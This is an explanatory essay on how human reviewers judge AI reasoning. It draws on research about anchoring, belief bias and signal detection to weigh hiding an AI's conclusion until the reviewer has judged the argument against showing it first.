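# Do reviewers judge the argument or the conclusion? Human review of AI reasoning and the order in which it is shown

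## What a reviewer is asked to do and how errors in review are measured

In a review, a second person checks a piece of work before anyone relies on it. Auditors check each other's files, referees read papers for journals, a second radiologist looks at the same X-ray, and more and more people review the output of AI models. The author is the person or model that produced the work, and the reviewer is whoever has to accept or reject it. In most of these settings the reviewer sees the author's conclusion before the argument for it, and some reviewers never read the argument. It is an open question whether that order does harm, and whether temporarily hiding the conclusion would help reviewers catch more mistakes.

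In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a finance officer asks an AI model how much to pay on a supplier's invoice. The screen shows "Pay £19,400" and, beneath it, a grey line the officer can click to see the model's reasoning. The officer approves the payment.

An observer could not tell how the officer had reached the decision. The officer may have skipped the reasoning without unfolding it. The officer may have read every line but leaned on the £19,400 already in mind, letting a doubtful step pass because it led to that figure. Or the officer may have deferred to the model because it had got the last three hundred invoices right, and used the ten minutes for something else. All three end in the same click, and all three let the error through when the model is wrong. Studies of AI assistance often count overreliance, meaning acceptance of an AI's output when it is wrong, but that count does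 not distinguish between skipping, leaning and deferring.

Skipping, leaning and deferring call for different remedies, though. A reviewer who skips the argument needs a reason to open it, or an argument short enough to be worth opening. Hiding the conclusion helps this reviewer only if it leaves nothing but the argument on the screen to approve. Leaning is the fault that hiding the conclusion could cure directly. It includes anchoring (the pull of a value or verdict seen beforehand) and belief bias (the habit of rating an argument by how believable its conclusion is). Deferring is often reasonable, since a reviewer who overrules a very reliable author will mostly be overruling correct work. It becomes a fault when the author's record is worse than the reviewer supposes, or when the harm from a missed error would far outweigh the effort of checking.

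By changing one thing at a time, an experimenter can distinguish reviewers who skip the reasoning, those who are swayed by the answer, and those who sensibly defer to the author. If the experimenter adds an error to the reasoning but leaves the answer alone, reviewers who skip the reasoning won't change their verdict. If the experimenter keeps the reasoning but changes the answer printed above it, reviewers who are swayed by the answer will find the same steps more or less convincing. If the experimenter tells reviewers that the author has recently been wrong one time in five, those who were sensibly deferring will start to check.

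### Anchoring and how well it has replicated

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, named anchoring and gave its best-known demonstration. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw the number 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the gap. In a second demonstration, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students made their own anchors from the first few multiplications, so a reviewer's own rough first answer may act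 as an anchor too.

The anchoring effect has held up well in the large replication projects. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, retested it on 6,344 people in 36 samples, using quantities such as the population of Chicago and the height of Mount Everest. They found a larger standardised effect than the original study, which was a 1995 experiment by Jacowitz and Kahneman rather than the wheel-of-fortune experiment. However, according to a LessWrong post that draws on the raw data, *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, participants in the replication learned, truthfully, whether the quantity was above or below the anchor, so the anchor gave them useful information. The post also reports that the difference between the groups' answers was smaller than in 1995 for every quantity. The larger standardised effect probably comes from a different calculation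 or from answers that were less spread out.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis in *Management Science*, pools 2,601 effect sizes and finds an average of 0.825 standard deviations. This is a large effect, and it remains large after correcting for unpublished null results. But it shrinks or disappears when the anchor is a random number or just happens to be in view. *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies, finds a moderate effect in experiments on prices, smaller than the early papers reported. The LessWrong post describes two replications of such experiments that set the anchor by rolling dice in front of participants and found no anchoring.

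The well-known wheel-of-fortune demonstration, which uses a random number as the anchor, is probably the poorest guide to what happens in review. The finding that replicates reliably is that people move their estimates toward a number that might be informative. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment on 1,968 people, supports this reading: estimates shifted less when the anchor was uninformative and when people felt they knew the subject. A page break between the anchor and the estimate made little or no difference, so changing the layout alone may not fix the problem.

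An author's stated conclusion is about as informative as an anchor can be, so we should expect reviewers to drift toward it and hesitate to call the drift a mistake. The LessWrong post argues that a person who knows little about a quantity should give weight to a number someone has suggested, and that anchors ruin estimates in the laboratory only because experimenters pick absurd ones. This seems right but incomplete. In real review the anchor is usually correct, and moving toward it usually makes the reviewer more accurate. The drift does harm only when the author is wrong, but review exists to catch those errors.

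In nearly all of this research, participants estimate a number, whereas a reviewer accepts or rejects. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler and colleagues ran four studies on 898 people, and anchoring disappeared in the two that departed from the classical design. This evidence is thin, but it is a reason to test the numerical results on accept-or-reject decisions before applying them there.

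### What the reviewer has to work with

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that an AI model writes before its answer or, for an AI agent, the log of its reasoning and actions. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, its models may produce from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) for a single response. The company's programming interface does not show these tokens.

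People who click to see a model's reasoning usually read something other than the raw trace. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for its Claude models, explains that the visible text is always a summary written by a different model, never the raw trace. On recent Claude models, the interface returns no reasoning text unless the developer requests it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, distinguish the trace from the "representation", the form in which users see it. A summary may leave out the faulty step, in which case even a careful reader won't find it there. Companies also display reasoning for purposes other than helping people find faults. OpenAI told TechRadar, for *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*, that seeing how a model reasons "helps build trust in its answers".

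Much of the evidence from the professions comes from tasks like the second reading of an X-ray, which differs from checking a text of this kind. The film exists independently of the first radiologist's report, so a second radiologist can read it without seeing that report and still have everything the job requires. The typical error is a missed shadow, which the second radiologist finds by looking at the lungs.

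A reviewer of a written argument examines the author's text itself, checking whether each step follows from the one before. Because the author arranged those steps to reach a conclusion, a competent reader can often guess it even when the last line is deleted. Blinding is therefore less complete than in radiology, and a result from that field may not apply here. Many real tasks combine checking an argument with checking the source material. The finance officer can follow the model's reasoning or recalculate the sum from the contract. If the officer recalculates it, the model's reasoning hardly matters.

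How accurately people review an AI's answer can depend heavily on whether they can solve the problem themselves. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, together with an AI's answer, and asked whether the answer was right. Participants who saw only the answer judged it correctly 80% of the time on problems where they had said they knew the solution at once, but 46.7% of the time, slightly below chance, on problems they could not solve. Other participants, who saw the full reasoning trace, were correct 58.9% of the time on problems they could not solve. The groups are small, but researchers who don't ask whether reviewers could have solved the problem themselves may credit the explanation for accuracy that came from prior knowledge.

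### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

The hit rate is the share of flawed work that a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound work that the reviewer flags. Both are needed to judge a reviewer's performance, since a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect hit rate.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for any task of telling two kinds of thing apart, turns the pair into two more useful numbers. It supposes that each piece of work gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness, stronger on average for flawed work than for sound work, with the same bell-shaped spread around both averages. The reviewer flags whatever exceeds a cut-off. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages. The threshold, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them:

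d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. A d′ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell flawed work from sound work. A negative c means the reviewer flags work readily, and a positive c means the reviewer lets most work pass.

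Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of flawed work and wrongly flags 20% of sound work. Then d′ is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68, and c is 0. After the firm brings in a new procedure, the reviewer catches 90% of flawed work but wrongly flags 34% of sound work. Since z(90%) = 1.28 and z(34%) = −0.41, d′ is now 1.69, the same as before to within rounding, while c has fallen to −0.43. The reviewer catches more errors because they have become more suspicious of all work, not because they are better at telling flawed work from sound. In a pile of 100 items with ten flawed ones, the new procedure catches one more error and sends back about thirteen more pieces of sound work. If the false alarm rate had stayed at 20%, d′ would have risen to 2.12, and the reviewer would have been better at telling the two apart.

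A lower threshold for flagging errors may still be worthwhile. If a missed error kills someone and a false alarm wastes an hour, the firm should accept more false alarms to miss fewer errors. But it could have got the same result by telling the reviewer to be stricter, and a study that reports only the errors caught cannot show whether a procedure did more than make reviewers stricter.

Palod and colleagues report enough data to calculate d′ and c for real reviewers. Each of their conditions had 25 people, who each judged four right and four wrong AI answers. Subtracting the acceptance rates from 100% gives the hit rate for wrong answers and the false alarm rate for right ones, which are the inputs to the formulas.

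| What people saw with the answer | Wrong answers rejected (hits) | Right answers rejected (false alarms) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 45.8% | 39.6% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| The full reasoning trace | 46.0% | 25.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| A summary of the trace | 49.0% | 34.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| An argument for the answer | 42.0% | 26.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 53.1% | 32.3% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

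The d′ column shows that people who read the trace told right answers from wrong about as well as people who read both sides, but were readier to accept answers. This does not support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces persuade without informing and that only the two-sided explanation improves discrimination. The trace helped people recognise right answers but did not help them catch wrong ones. With only about a hundred right and a hundred wrong answers judged per condition, even the rise in d′ from 0.16 to 0.57 could be chance, so the table is better used as an illustration than as a finding.

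The study's headline measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 41.9% for people who saw the trace, but this figure depends heavily on the share of wrong answers in the test, which the researchers set at half. If the AI had erred one time in twenty and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, false trust would have been under 4%. Hit and false-alarm rates don't depend directly on the mix of right and wrong answers, although reviewers may well change their threshold once they notice how rare errors are.

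### Finding the step, and errors behind right answers

Localisation means naming the step where the error lies. It is a stricter test than detection, in which a reviewer scores a hit by rejecting flawed work, even on a hunch or for a bad reason.

Lim and colleagues measured review errors by planting a single error in otherwise correct traces and asking 50 people to pick the faulty step, say there was none, or say they could not tell. The traces came in six formats. With a plain chain of steps, people picked the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly flagged 7.7% of sound traces. Two more elaborate formats had nearly equal false-alarm rates, around 20%, but people found the planted error 90.5% of the time when the trace split the problem into smaller problems and only 57.1% of the time when it set out a plan and then carried it out. The traces averaged about four steps, so a blind guess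 at the step would have been right roughly a quarter of the time. These figures should not be expected to hold for a reviewer who has to read thousands of words.

A right-answer error is a mistake in reasoning that still reaches the correct final answer. In the earlier invoice example, the supplier delivered goods worth £20,000, the contract gives a 5% discount, and delivery costs £400, so the firm owes £20,000 − £1,000 + £400 = £19,400. If the model took the discount to be 3%, subtracted £600, and forgot the delivery charge, it would also arrive at £19,400. The officer was right to pay that amount. But if the firm uses the same reasoning next month on goods worth £30,000, it will pay £29,100 instead of the £28,900 it owes.

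Whether the officer's approval counts as a miss depends on what the officer was supposed to check. It is a success by the standard of Palod and colleagues, who scored people on whether the answer was right, but a failure by that of Lim and colleagues, who asked for the faulty step. The distinction matters more with AI models than one might expect because, as Palod and colleagues point out from earlier work, the correctness of a trace is only loosely linked to that of its answer. A visible conclusion should also mislead a reviewer of the reasoning most when the answer is right but the reasoning is wrong. An officer who has independently confirmed the £19,400 has every reason to pay it and very little reason to look for two mistakes that cancel out.

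## The case for hiding the conclusion until the argument has been judged

The case for hiding the conclusion rests on the idea that a judgement is worth something only if the evidence could have changed it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and essayist, gave a well-known version of this idea in *The Bottom Line* (2007). In his example, one of two sealed boxes holds a diamond, and various signs give evidence about which one. A blue stamp, for instance, is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. The owner of box B hires a clever arguer, who writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the space above with every sign that favours B and leaves out those that favour A. A curious inquirer lists the signs on both boxes before writing at the bottom that B has an 85% chance of holding the diamond.

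The two sheets may look much the same, but the inquirer's last line depended on the signs, while the arguer's depended only on which owner bid more. Yudkowsky concludes that the arguer's last line is evidence of who paid, and that nothing the arguer later writes above it can make it better evidence about the diamond.

This is too strong for someone reading the sheet. The blue stamp is still on the box, and Yudkowsky grants in a follow-up essay, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, that a reader who can look at the box can add up the signs without the arguer's help. The blogger dkl9 (2023) adds in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that a convincing case for a false claim is hard to make, so the existence of one is weak evidence for the claim. A commenter under *The Bottom Line* notes that a clever arguer cannot sabotage a machine-checkable proof, because if every step is valid,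 it doesn't matter which line the author wrote first. So the argument is strongest where the author chooses which evidence to mention, as in a recommendation to approve a loan, and weakest where the reader can check every step.

The economist Robin Hanson asked in the first comment how a reader could ever tell whether the conclusion or the analysis came first. For an AI model, the order of the text doesn't settle this. The reasoning trace comes before the answer, as it would if the model had analyzed the question before reaching a conclusion, but the trace and the answer are only loosely linked.

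Yudkowsky meant the essay as "a caution for your own thinking", and warned against using it to dismiss other people's arguments. It therefore applies most directly to the reviewer, who also writes a bottom line, "approved". Suppose the finance officer decides to approve as soon as they see "Pay £19,400", then looks through the model's reasoning for grounds to agree. The officer is now the clever arguer, and the approval is evidence only of what the model printed, not the independent second opinion the firm wanted.

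### Belief bias

Psychologists have studied whether readers do this by giving them arguments whose logic conflicts with common sense. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, asked 24 students whether a conclusion followed necessarily from a short prose passage. Each passage contained two premises, such as these:

*No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive.*

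It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people believe. It does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which everybody believes, because the premises leave open the possibility that every addictive thing is a cigarette. By swapping the terms around, the researchers could pair valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. The students accepted them at these rates:

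| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid argument | 92% | 8% |

When the conclusion was believable, validity made no difference. The effect of belief was smaller in two further experiments with 64 and 32 students, but it persisted even when the instructions stressed twice that only conclusions that followed logically deserved a "yes". In the last experiment, students were right 97% of the time when logic and belief agreed and 43% of the time when they conflicted.

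Evans and colleagues also recorded some of the students thinking aloud. In about a quarter of the recordings, students mentioned a premise before the conclusion, and belief bias was lowest in these. On invalid arguments with believable conclusions, students who went from premises to conclusion sided with belief 54% of the time, compared with 73% for those who mentioned only the conclusion and 78% for those who went from conclusion to premises. This is about the strongest support in the 1983 study for reading the argument first, but the students chose their own order, and perhaps the better reasoners simply prefer to start with the premises.

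### Better judgement or a stricter threshold?

In the table, students accepted valid arguments 38 percentage points more often than invalid ones when the conclusion was unbelievable, but no more often when it was believable. For years psychologists took this to mean that people reason better about conclusions they don't believe. One explanation was that people check the logic only when they disagree with the conclusion.

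A difference between percentages is a poor measure of discrimination, however, because it changes when the threshold moves. Someone with a d′ of 1 and a neutral threshold accepts 69% of valid arguments and 31% of invalid ones, a gap of 38 points. If the same person becomes more lenient by one standard deviation, the rates rise to 93% and 69% and the gap shrinks to 24 points, although the person is still as good at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

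Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants using signal detection theory. They estimated discrimination at 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, and the data favoured no difference between the two by a factor of about seven. On this account, a believable conclusion makes people readier to accept an argument without making them worse at judging it. The 1983 figures don't fit this account neatly, because the d′ calculated from them is higher for unbelievable conclusions in all three experiments (1.43 against 0.67 in the second). But those experiments were small and used very few forms of argument, and pooling answers across people can distort such estimates, so the reanalysis deserves more weight.

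*The neural correlates of belief bias*, a brain-imaging paper that summarizes the dispute, reports an exception from earlier work by Trippas and colleagues, who found that believability did affect accuracy when people of higher cognitive ability judged complex arguments with unlimited time. This exception matters for professional review because those conditions seem closer to an auditor's than to those of a student hurrying through a test booklet.

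Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, asked whether people stay lenient when every conclusion they see is believable. They showed one group of students only believable conclusions and another only unbelievable ones. The believable group accepted more arguments, valid and invalid alike. If believable conclusions merely made arguments feel stronger, each group should have adjusted its threshold to the arguments it saw, and the difference between the groups should have disappeared. AI models rarely give answers that look absurd, so their reviewers are mostly in the position of the believable group.

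All this weakens the case for hiding the conclusion but doesn't defeat it. If a plausible conclusion only makes reviewers more lenient, hiding it will only make them stricter, and a firm might achieve the same by telling them to be strict. But such instructions don't work reliably. *Debiasing by instruction* (Evans, Newstead and colleagues, 1994) reports an experiment in which belief bias persisted despite instructions emphasising logical necessity, contrary to the result of an earlier experiment.

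Reviewers also become less accurate when their threshold for flagging work shifts with the plausibility of the conclusion. Suppose the reviewer from the earlier example, who catches 80% of flawed work and wrongly flags 20% of sound work, finds half the conclusions plausible. If the threshold rises by half a standard deviation for those and falls by the same amount for the rest, the reviewer catches 77% and wrongly flags 23% overall, slightly worse on both. This assumes that plausible conclusions are no more often right than others, which is true in the laboratory because experimenters arrange it. Outside the laboratory, a reviewer who ignores plausibility loses useful evidence about whether the answer is right, though plausibility is a much poorer clue to whether the reasoning is sound.

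### A direct test of reading order

The think-aloud recordings suggested an experiment, which Lambell, Evans and Handley (1999) reported in *Belief Bias, Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task*. They gave 80 students the 1983 arguments on a computer screen, with the conclusion either above or below the premises. Half the students in each group also had to wait three seconds between seeing the first part and seeing the rest.

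| What came first | Invalid arguments rejected (hits) | Valid arguments rejected (false alarms) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | 44% | 21% | 0.66 |
| Conclusion | 57% | 46% | 0.28 |

Students who saw the conclusion first were worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, as advocates of hiding it would predict. They also took longer, 19.4 seconds compared with 15.6. They rejected more of the invalid arguments, but because they were more likely to reject any argument, so counting only the errors caught would wrongly favor showing the conclusion first.

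Belief bias, however, did not change reliably. Students accepted believable conclusions 31 points more often than unbelievable ones when the premises came first and 25 points more often when the conclusion came first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The three-second wait changed neither the effect of logic nor the effect of belief. Lambell and colleagues suggest that people naturally reason from premises to conclusion, and that putting the conclusion first makes it harder to picture what the premises describe. They also cite earlier findings that people show belief bias even when they have to produce a conclusion themselves.

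So the experiment supports reading the argument first, but for a different reason from the one that prompted the experiment. It is a single study of very short arguments, and the effect on discrimination was barely statistically significant. No participant judged the argument before seeing the conclusion, which conclusion-blind review requires.

### What an independent reviewer is worth

Arithmetic shows why the advocates care about independence. Suppose authors make an error in 10% of cases and a reviewer who judges independently catches 70% of those errors. The reviewer then misses the other 30%, which leaves undetected errors in 3% of all cases.

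Now suppose the reviewer sees the conclusion and simply adopts it in 40% of cases. In those cases every error gets through, which adds 40% of 10%, or 4%. In the other 60% the reviewer works as before and lets through 60% of 3%, or 1.8%. The total is 5.8%, nearly twice as much. In general, if authors err at rate *e*, the reviewer catches a share *h* of errors when judging independently, and the reviewer adopts the conclusion in a share *a* of cases:

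errors that slip through = *e* × [1 − *h*(1 − *a*)]

The reviewer's real catch rate has dropped from 70% to 42%. The firm would get the same rate by reviewing a random 60% of the cases, but it is paying for all of them to be reviewed and believes that someone has checked them all.

The same fault weakens review even more when there are extra reviewers. Two independent reviewers would let through 0.9% of cases (10% × 30% × 30%). If each separately adopts the conclusion 40% of the time, they would let through about 3.4%, which is more than the 3% that one independent reviewer would.

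The calculation leaves out false alarms. If a reviewer judging independently wrongly flags 20% of sound work, then out of 1,000 cases that reviewer catches 70 errors and sends back 180 sound pieces. A reviewer who adopts the conclusion 40% of the time catches 42 errors and sends back 108 sound pieces. Independent review therefore catches more errors, with the same number of false alarms per error caught.

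The figures are invented, and the 70% catch rate is the most doubtful. It assumes that a reviewer who can't see the conclusion finds errors as well as one who sees it and ignores it. If hiding the conclusion makes the argument harder to follow, the catch rate will fall, and below 42% the firm would do better to show the conclusion. The calculation for two reviewers also assumes that they don't miss the same errors, which is optimistic if they trained together.

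### Commit-then-reveal

Hiding the conclusion permanently would deprive reviewers of useful information, so most practical versions hide it only until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. Forensic laboratories use a similar procedure called sequential unmasking. For a short AI solution, it could work as follows.

A firm has bought goods worth £12,000. The contract gives 5% off the goods but nothing off delivery, which costs £400. The AI model writes:

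1. The goods cost £12,000 and delivery costs £400, which makes £12,400.
2. The contract gives a 5% discount, and 5% of £12,400 is £620.
3. Subtracting the discount leaves £11,780.
4. Pay £11,780.

The model has wrongly applied the discount to delivery. The firm owes £12,000 − £600 + £400 = £11,800.

Before the finance officer opens the case, the software masks line 4 and the figure in line 3, which would reveal the answer. It must also mask that figure anywhere else it appears, such as in a summary at the top or the request's subject line. The officer sees the rest of the reasoning, the invoice and the contract. The officer can still do the last subtraction, but only by reading the steps.

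The officer then marks each step as sound, faulty or unclear, enters the sum the firm owes, accepts or rejects the solution, and says how sure they are. The software saves these entries with the time and locks them before it shows "Pay £11,780".

The officer may now change the verdict, but the log keeps both verdicts and the reason for the change. Suppose the officer had marked step 2 as faulty and entered £11,800. The mismatch with £11,780 might lead the officer to recheck the contract, which would confirm the error. Or the officer might decide that the model knows these contracts better than they do, and accept. The log would then show a rejection at 10.42 that correctly identifies the faulty step, and an acceptance at 10.43 with the reason "deferred to the model". An ordinary approval record would show only the acceptance.

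Over a few hundred cases, the firm can count how often officers switched from a right verdict to a wrong one after seeing the conclusion, and how often they switched from wrong to right. To do this, it must later find out which verdicts were right. The count also covers only officers who had already committed to a verdict, and they may be more stubborn than usual. Still, it would measure how far the firm's own officers shift toward the conclusion in their actual work, which no laboratory study can do.

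### Tools that leave the conclusion to the person

Some researchers would go further and have the AI offer no conclusion at all. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) imagines two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you raise. Miller argues that current AI tools behave like Bluster, and that their explanations serve only to justify their recommendations. Miller calls tools modelled on Prudence "evaluative AI".

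Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as likely, without ranking them. When the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists what supports it (the lesion is on the back, is scarred and sometimes bleeds) and what counts against it (it is asymmetric, itches and has recently changed colour). The doctor can do the same for the other diagnoses before deciding.

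Commit-then-reveal only partly meets this standard. Miller classes it as cognitive forcing, a family of designs, tested in trials, that withhold an AI's answer to make people think. Miller objects that such a tool still explains only its own answer. It is like Bluster, except that "Bluster pauses before stating their opinion".

Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, takes up the proposal as "pre-conclusive" tools, which help a person reason but leave the final conclusion to that person. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool that shows the evidence for and against each diagnosis of a skin image. Its method, Weight of Evidence, scores how far each observation raises or lowers the odds of a hypothesis. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compares this approach with ordinary recommendations and with explanations alone in a controlled experiment. It finds that people rejected correct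 AI judgements less often than when they had only an explanation. This is a benefit, but it doesn't show that people caught more of the AI's errors.

An evaluative tool is harder to use to argue for a conclusion chosen in advance, because it has to list the evidence on both sides. It doesn't fully escape Yudkowsky's problem, though, because software that cuts seven diagnoses to three has already drawn some conclusions, and a doctor who trusts the shortlist will miss a cancer that the software left off. The proposal also changes the reviewer's job from checking an argument to comparing options. That doesn't help someone who must approve a finished audit or a written proof, because evidence for and against other options won't show whether each step follows from the one before.

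In a study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller cites, the best decisions came from those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixated on their first diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. This fits commit-then-reveal and evaluative AI fairly well, since both ask people for their own view and then give them something to test it against. It fits less well with any rule that reviewers should keep all conclusions out of mind while they read.

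### Will the reviewer read the argument?

The case for hiding the conclusion assumes that a reviewer who can't see it will read the argument. The reviewer might instead guess, or approve whatever is on the screen. Miller calls it "a very real risk" that people who ignore recommendations and explanations would ignore evidence too.

Miller replies that evaluative AI gives people control over which options they examine and follows the way they naturally make decisions, whereas a recommendation interrupts that process. Miller also notes that the studies in which people ignored explanations mostly tested members of the public with little at stake, and that experts may behave differently. Both points are reasonable, but they are predictions, and Miller concedes that people will probably like such tools less because they demand more work. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical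 case study, repeats the warning that decision-makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. When Miller described the two friends at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, but people in a lecture hall can choose Prudence without having to do the extra work. Miller limits the proposal to infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where people have time to explore.

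Commit-then-reveal is a more practical answer because a reviewer who has to name the faulty step and enter a figure can't just answer "accept". Guesses are then easier to detect, for example when a figure matches nothing in the contract, and a firm can plant errors to find out who is reading. This works better for calculations than for arguments about, say, whether a merger is wise, where a reviewer can mark every step "sound" in ten seconds.

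Suppose reviewers do guess, and the reviewer in the earlier example skips the argument in 40% of cases even with the conclusion hidden. If the reviewer approves those cases by default, errors that the reviewer approves still make up 5.8% of all cases, so the firm has gained nothing. If the reviewer flips a coin instead, that figure falls to 3.8%, but the reviewer also sends back 288 of the 900 sound pieces of work, compared with 108 when the conclusion was visible.

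## The case for showing the conclusion first

People who would show the conclusion first think reviewers are often right to rely on it. The calculation in favour of independent review counted it as a lapse whenever a reviewer adopted the author's conclusion. But if an author is usually right, their reaching a conclusion is a reason to believe it. Yudkowsky's clever arguer is a special case, because he would have written the same conclusion whatever signs were on the boxes.

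### When the reviewer's doubt is probably mistaken

The independent reviewer from that calculation flags 70% of flawed work and 20% of sound work. If an author is right 90% of the time, then out of 1,000 cases the reviewer flags 70 flawed ones and 180 sound ones, so only 28% of the flags point to a real error. If the author is right 99% of the time, the same reviewer flags 7 of 10 flawed cases and 198 of 990 sound ones. Only 3.4% of the flags then point to a real error, because there are far fewer errors to find.

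The general rule is easiest to write in odds:

odds of an error after a flag = odds before the flag × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

Here the ratio is 70 ÷ 20 = 3.5. If an author is right 90% of the time, the odds of an error are 1 to 9, and a flag raises them to 3.5 to 9. A flag is more likely right than wrong only if the author errs in more than two cases out of nine. If the author errs less often than that, a reviewer who only wants to be right about the case in hand should accept the work despite the doubt. But flagging the 90% author's work is still worthwhile if missing an error is more than about 2.6 times as bad as rechecking sound work. For an author who is right 99% of the time, missing an error has to be about 28 times as bad.

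Mathematicians seem to do something like this intuitively. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) interviewed 95 people, nearly all journal editors, and collected about 100 technical referee reports. Editors said that referees read a proof by an established author less closely than one by a recent PhD. Referees look harder when a paper falls outside the areas where its author has a record. One editor said that the process would break down if every paper got the same scrutiny.

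The reply is that a firm employs a reviewer to supply a second, independent signal. With the 90% author, a case has a 28% chance of an error if the reviewer flags a doubt and a 4% chance if not. If the reviewer has a doubt but keeps quiet, everyone who relies on the review will put the chance at 4%. Now suppose two independent reviewers each have a doubt about the same case. This happens in 49 flawed cases and 36 sound ones, so the chance of an error is 58%. Each reviewer alone had good reason to accept, but if both do, nobody learns that the work is more likely wrong than right. With the 99% author, it would take four such doubts to raise the chance of an error above 50%, but fewer would still be worth knowing about.

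Some readers rely on a referee's approval. In *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011) interviewed nine research mathematicians, one of whom did not check published proofs for correctness, saying, "If it's in a journal, I assume it is." If the referee had passed a proof because of the author's name, this reader would also be trusting the name, while believing that a second person had checked the proof.

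So the reviewer should report the doubt, and whoever makes the decision should weigh it against the author's record. That also keeps them from both discounting the doubt for the same reason. But the calculation doesn't depend on what the conclusion is or when the reviewer sees it. A finance officer who knows that the model is right 99% of the time can defer to it while "Pay £19,400" is still masked. The author's record is a good reason not to call all deference bias, but it doesn't justify showing the conclusion first.

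### Knowing where an argument is going

A better reason for putting the conclusion first is that readers follow a text more easily when they know what it is for. Bransford and Johnson (1972) played 52 people a recording about a procedure, which included the line "First, you arrange things into different groups depending on their makeup." One group learned beforehand that the passage was about washing clothes, another learned this only afterwards, and a third never did, according to InThinking's page for psychology students, *Bransford and Johnson (1972)*. Those who knew the topic beforehand understood the passage better and recalled more of it, according to the review *The Influence of Prior Knowledge on Memory*. A companion experiment used a passage that made little sense without a picture. People who saw the picture first recalled 8.0 ideas on average, and those who saw it afterwards or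 not at all recalled 3.6, according to Nail IB's *The Power of Context in Text Comprehension Bransford & Johnson's Study*.

However, the question may give readers all the context they need without the conclusion, and commit-then-reveal leaves the question in view. The officer who can't see "Pay £19,400" still knows that the reasoning is about what to pay on an invoice.

Britt and Larson (2003), in *Constructing representations of arguments*, provide more direct evidence because they moved the claim itself. In three experiments, people read simple two-clause arguments, each made up of a claim and a reason. They read the arguments faster and later recalled them more accurately when the claim came first. Lambell and colleagues' students, by contrast, were slower and less accurate when the conclusion came first. The results may differ because Lambell's students had to judge the arguments, while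 Britt and Larson's readers had to understand them.

An overview may also draw attention away from detail. Mayer and Bromage (1980), in *Difference recall protocols for technical texts due to advance organizers*, gave 108 undergraduates a text about a new programming language, with a short framework for understanding it either before or after. Those who got the framework first recalled more of the concepts and drew more new inferences, while those who got it afterwards recalled more of the technical details. A reviewer needs both, but needs the technical details to catch errors such as a wrong discount rate or a dropped minus sign.

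People who check long arguments professionally say they begin with the claim. One mathematician in Weber and Mejia-Ramos's study first asks whether the theorem is likely to be true and what the author would have to show to prove it. The mathematician then looks for the main idea and checks whether it works, reasoning that if it does, the details probably will too. An editor told Greiffenhagen about opening a 70-page paper at page 37, "because I know that this is where the action has to be". To pick that page, a reader has to know what the paper is meant to prove.

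Mathematicians may not read proofs the way they say they do. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock tracked the eyes of 12 mathematicians and 18 undergraduates as they judged six short proofs. A reader who began with an overview would glance at the last line early, but the mathematicians first looked at it, on average, halfway through their reading time. One of them said afterwards that she usually scans a proof before reading it line by line, but her eye movements showed no scan. The mathematicians differed from the students mainly because they moved back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, apparently to work out why one followed from the other. These undergraduate proofs may have been too short to need an overview, but a later eye-tracking study, *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, found no skimming of research papers either.

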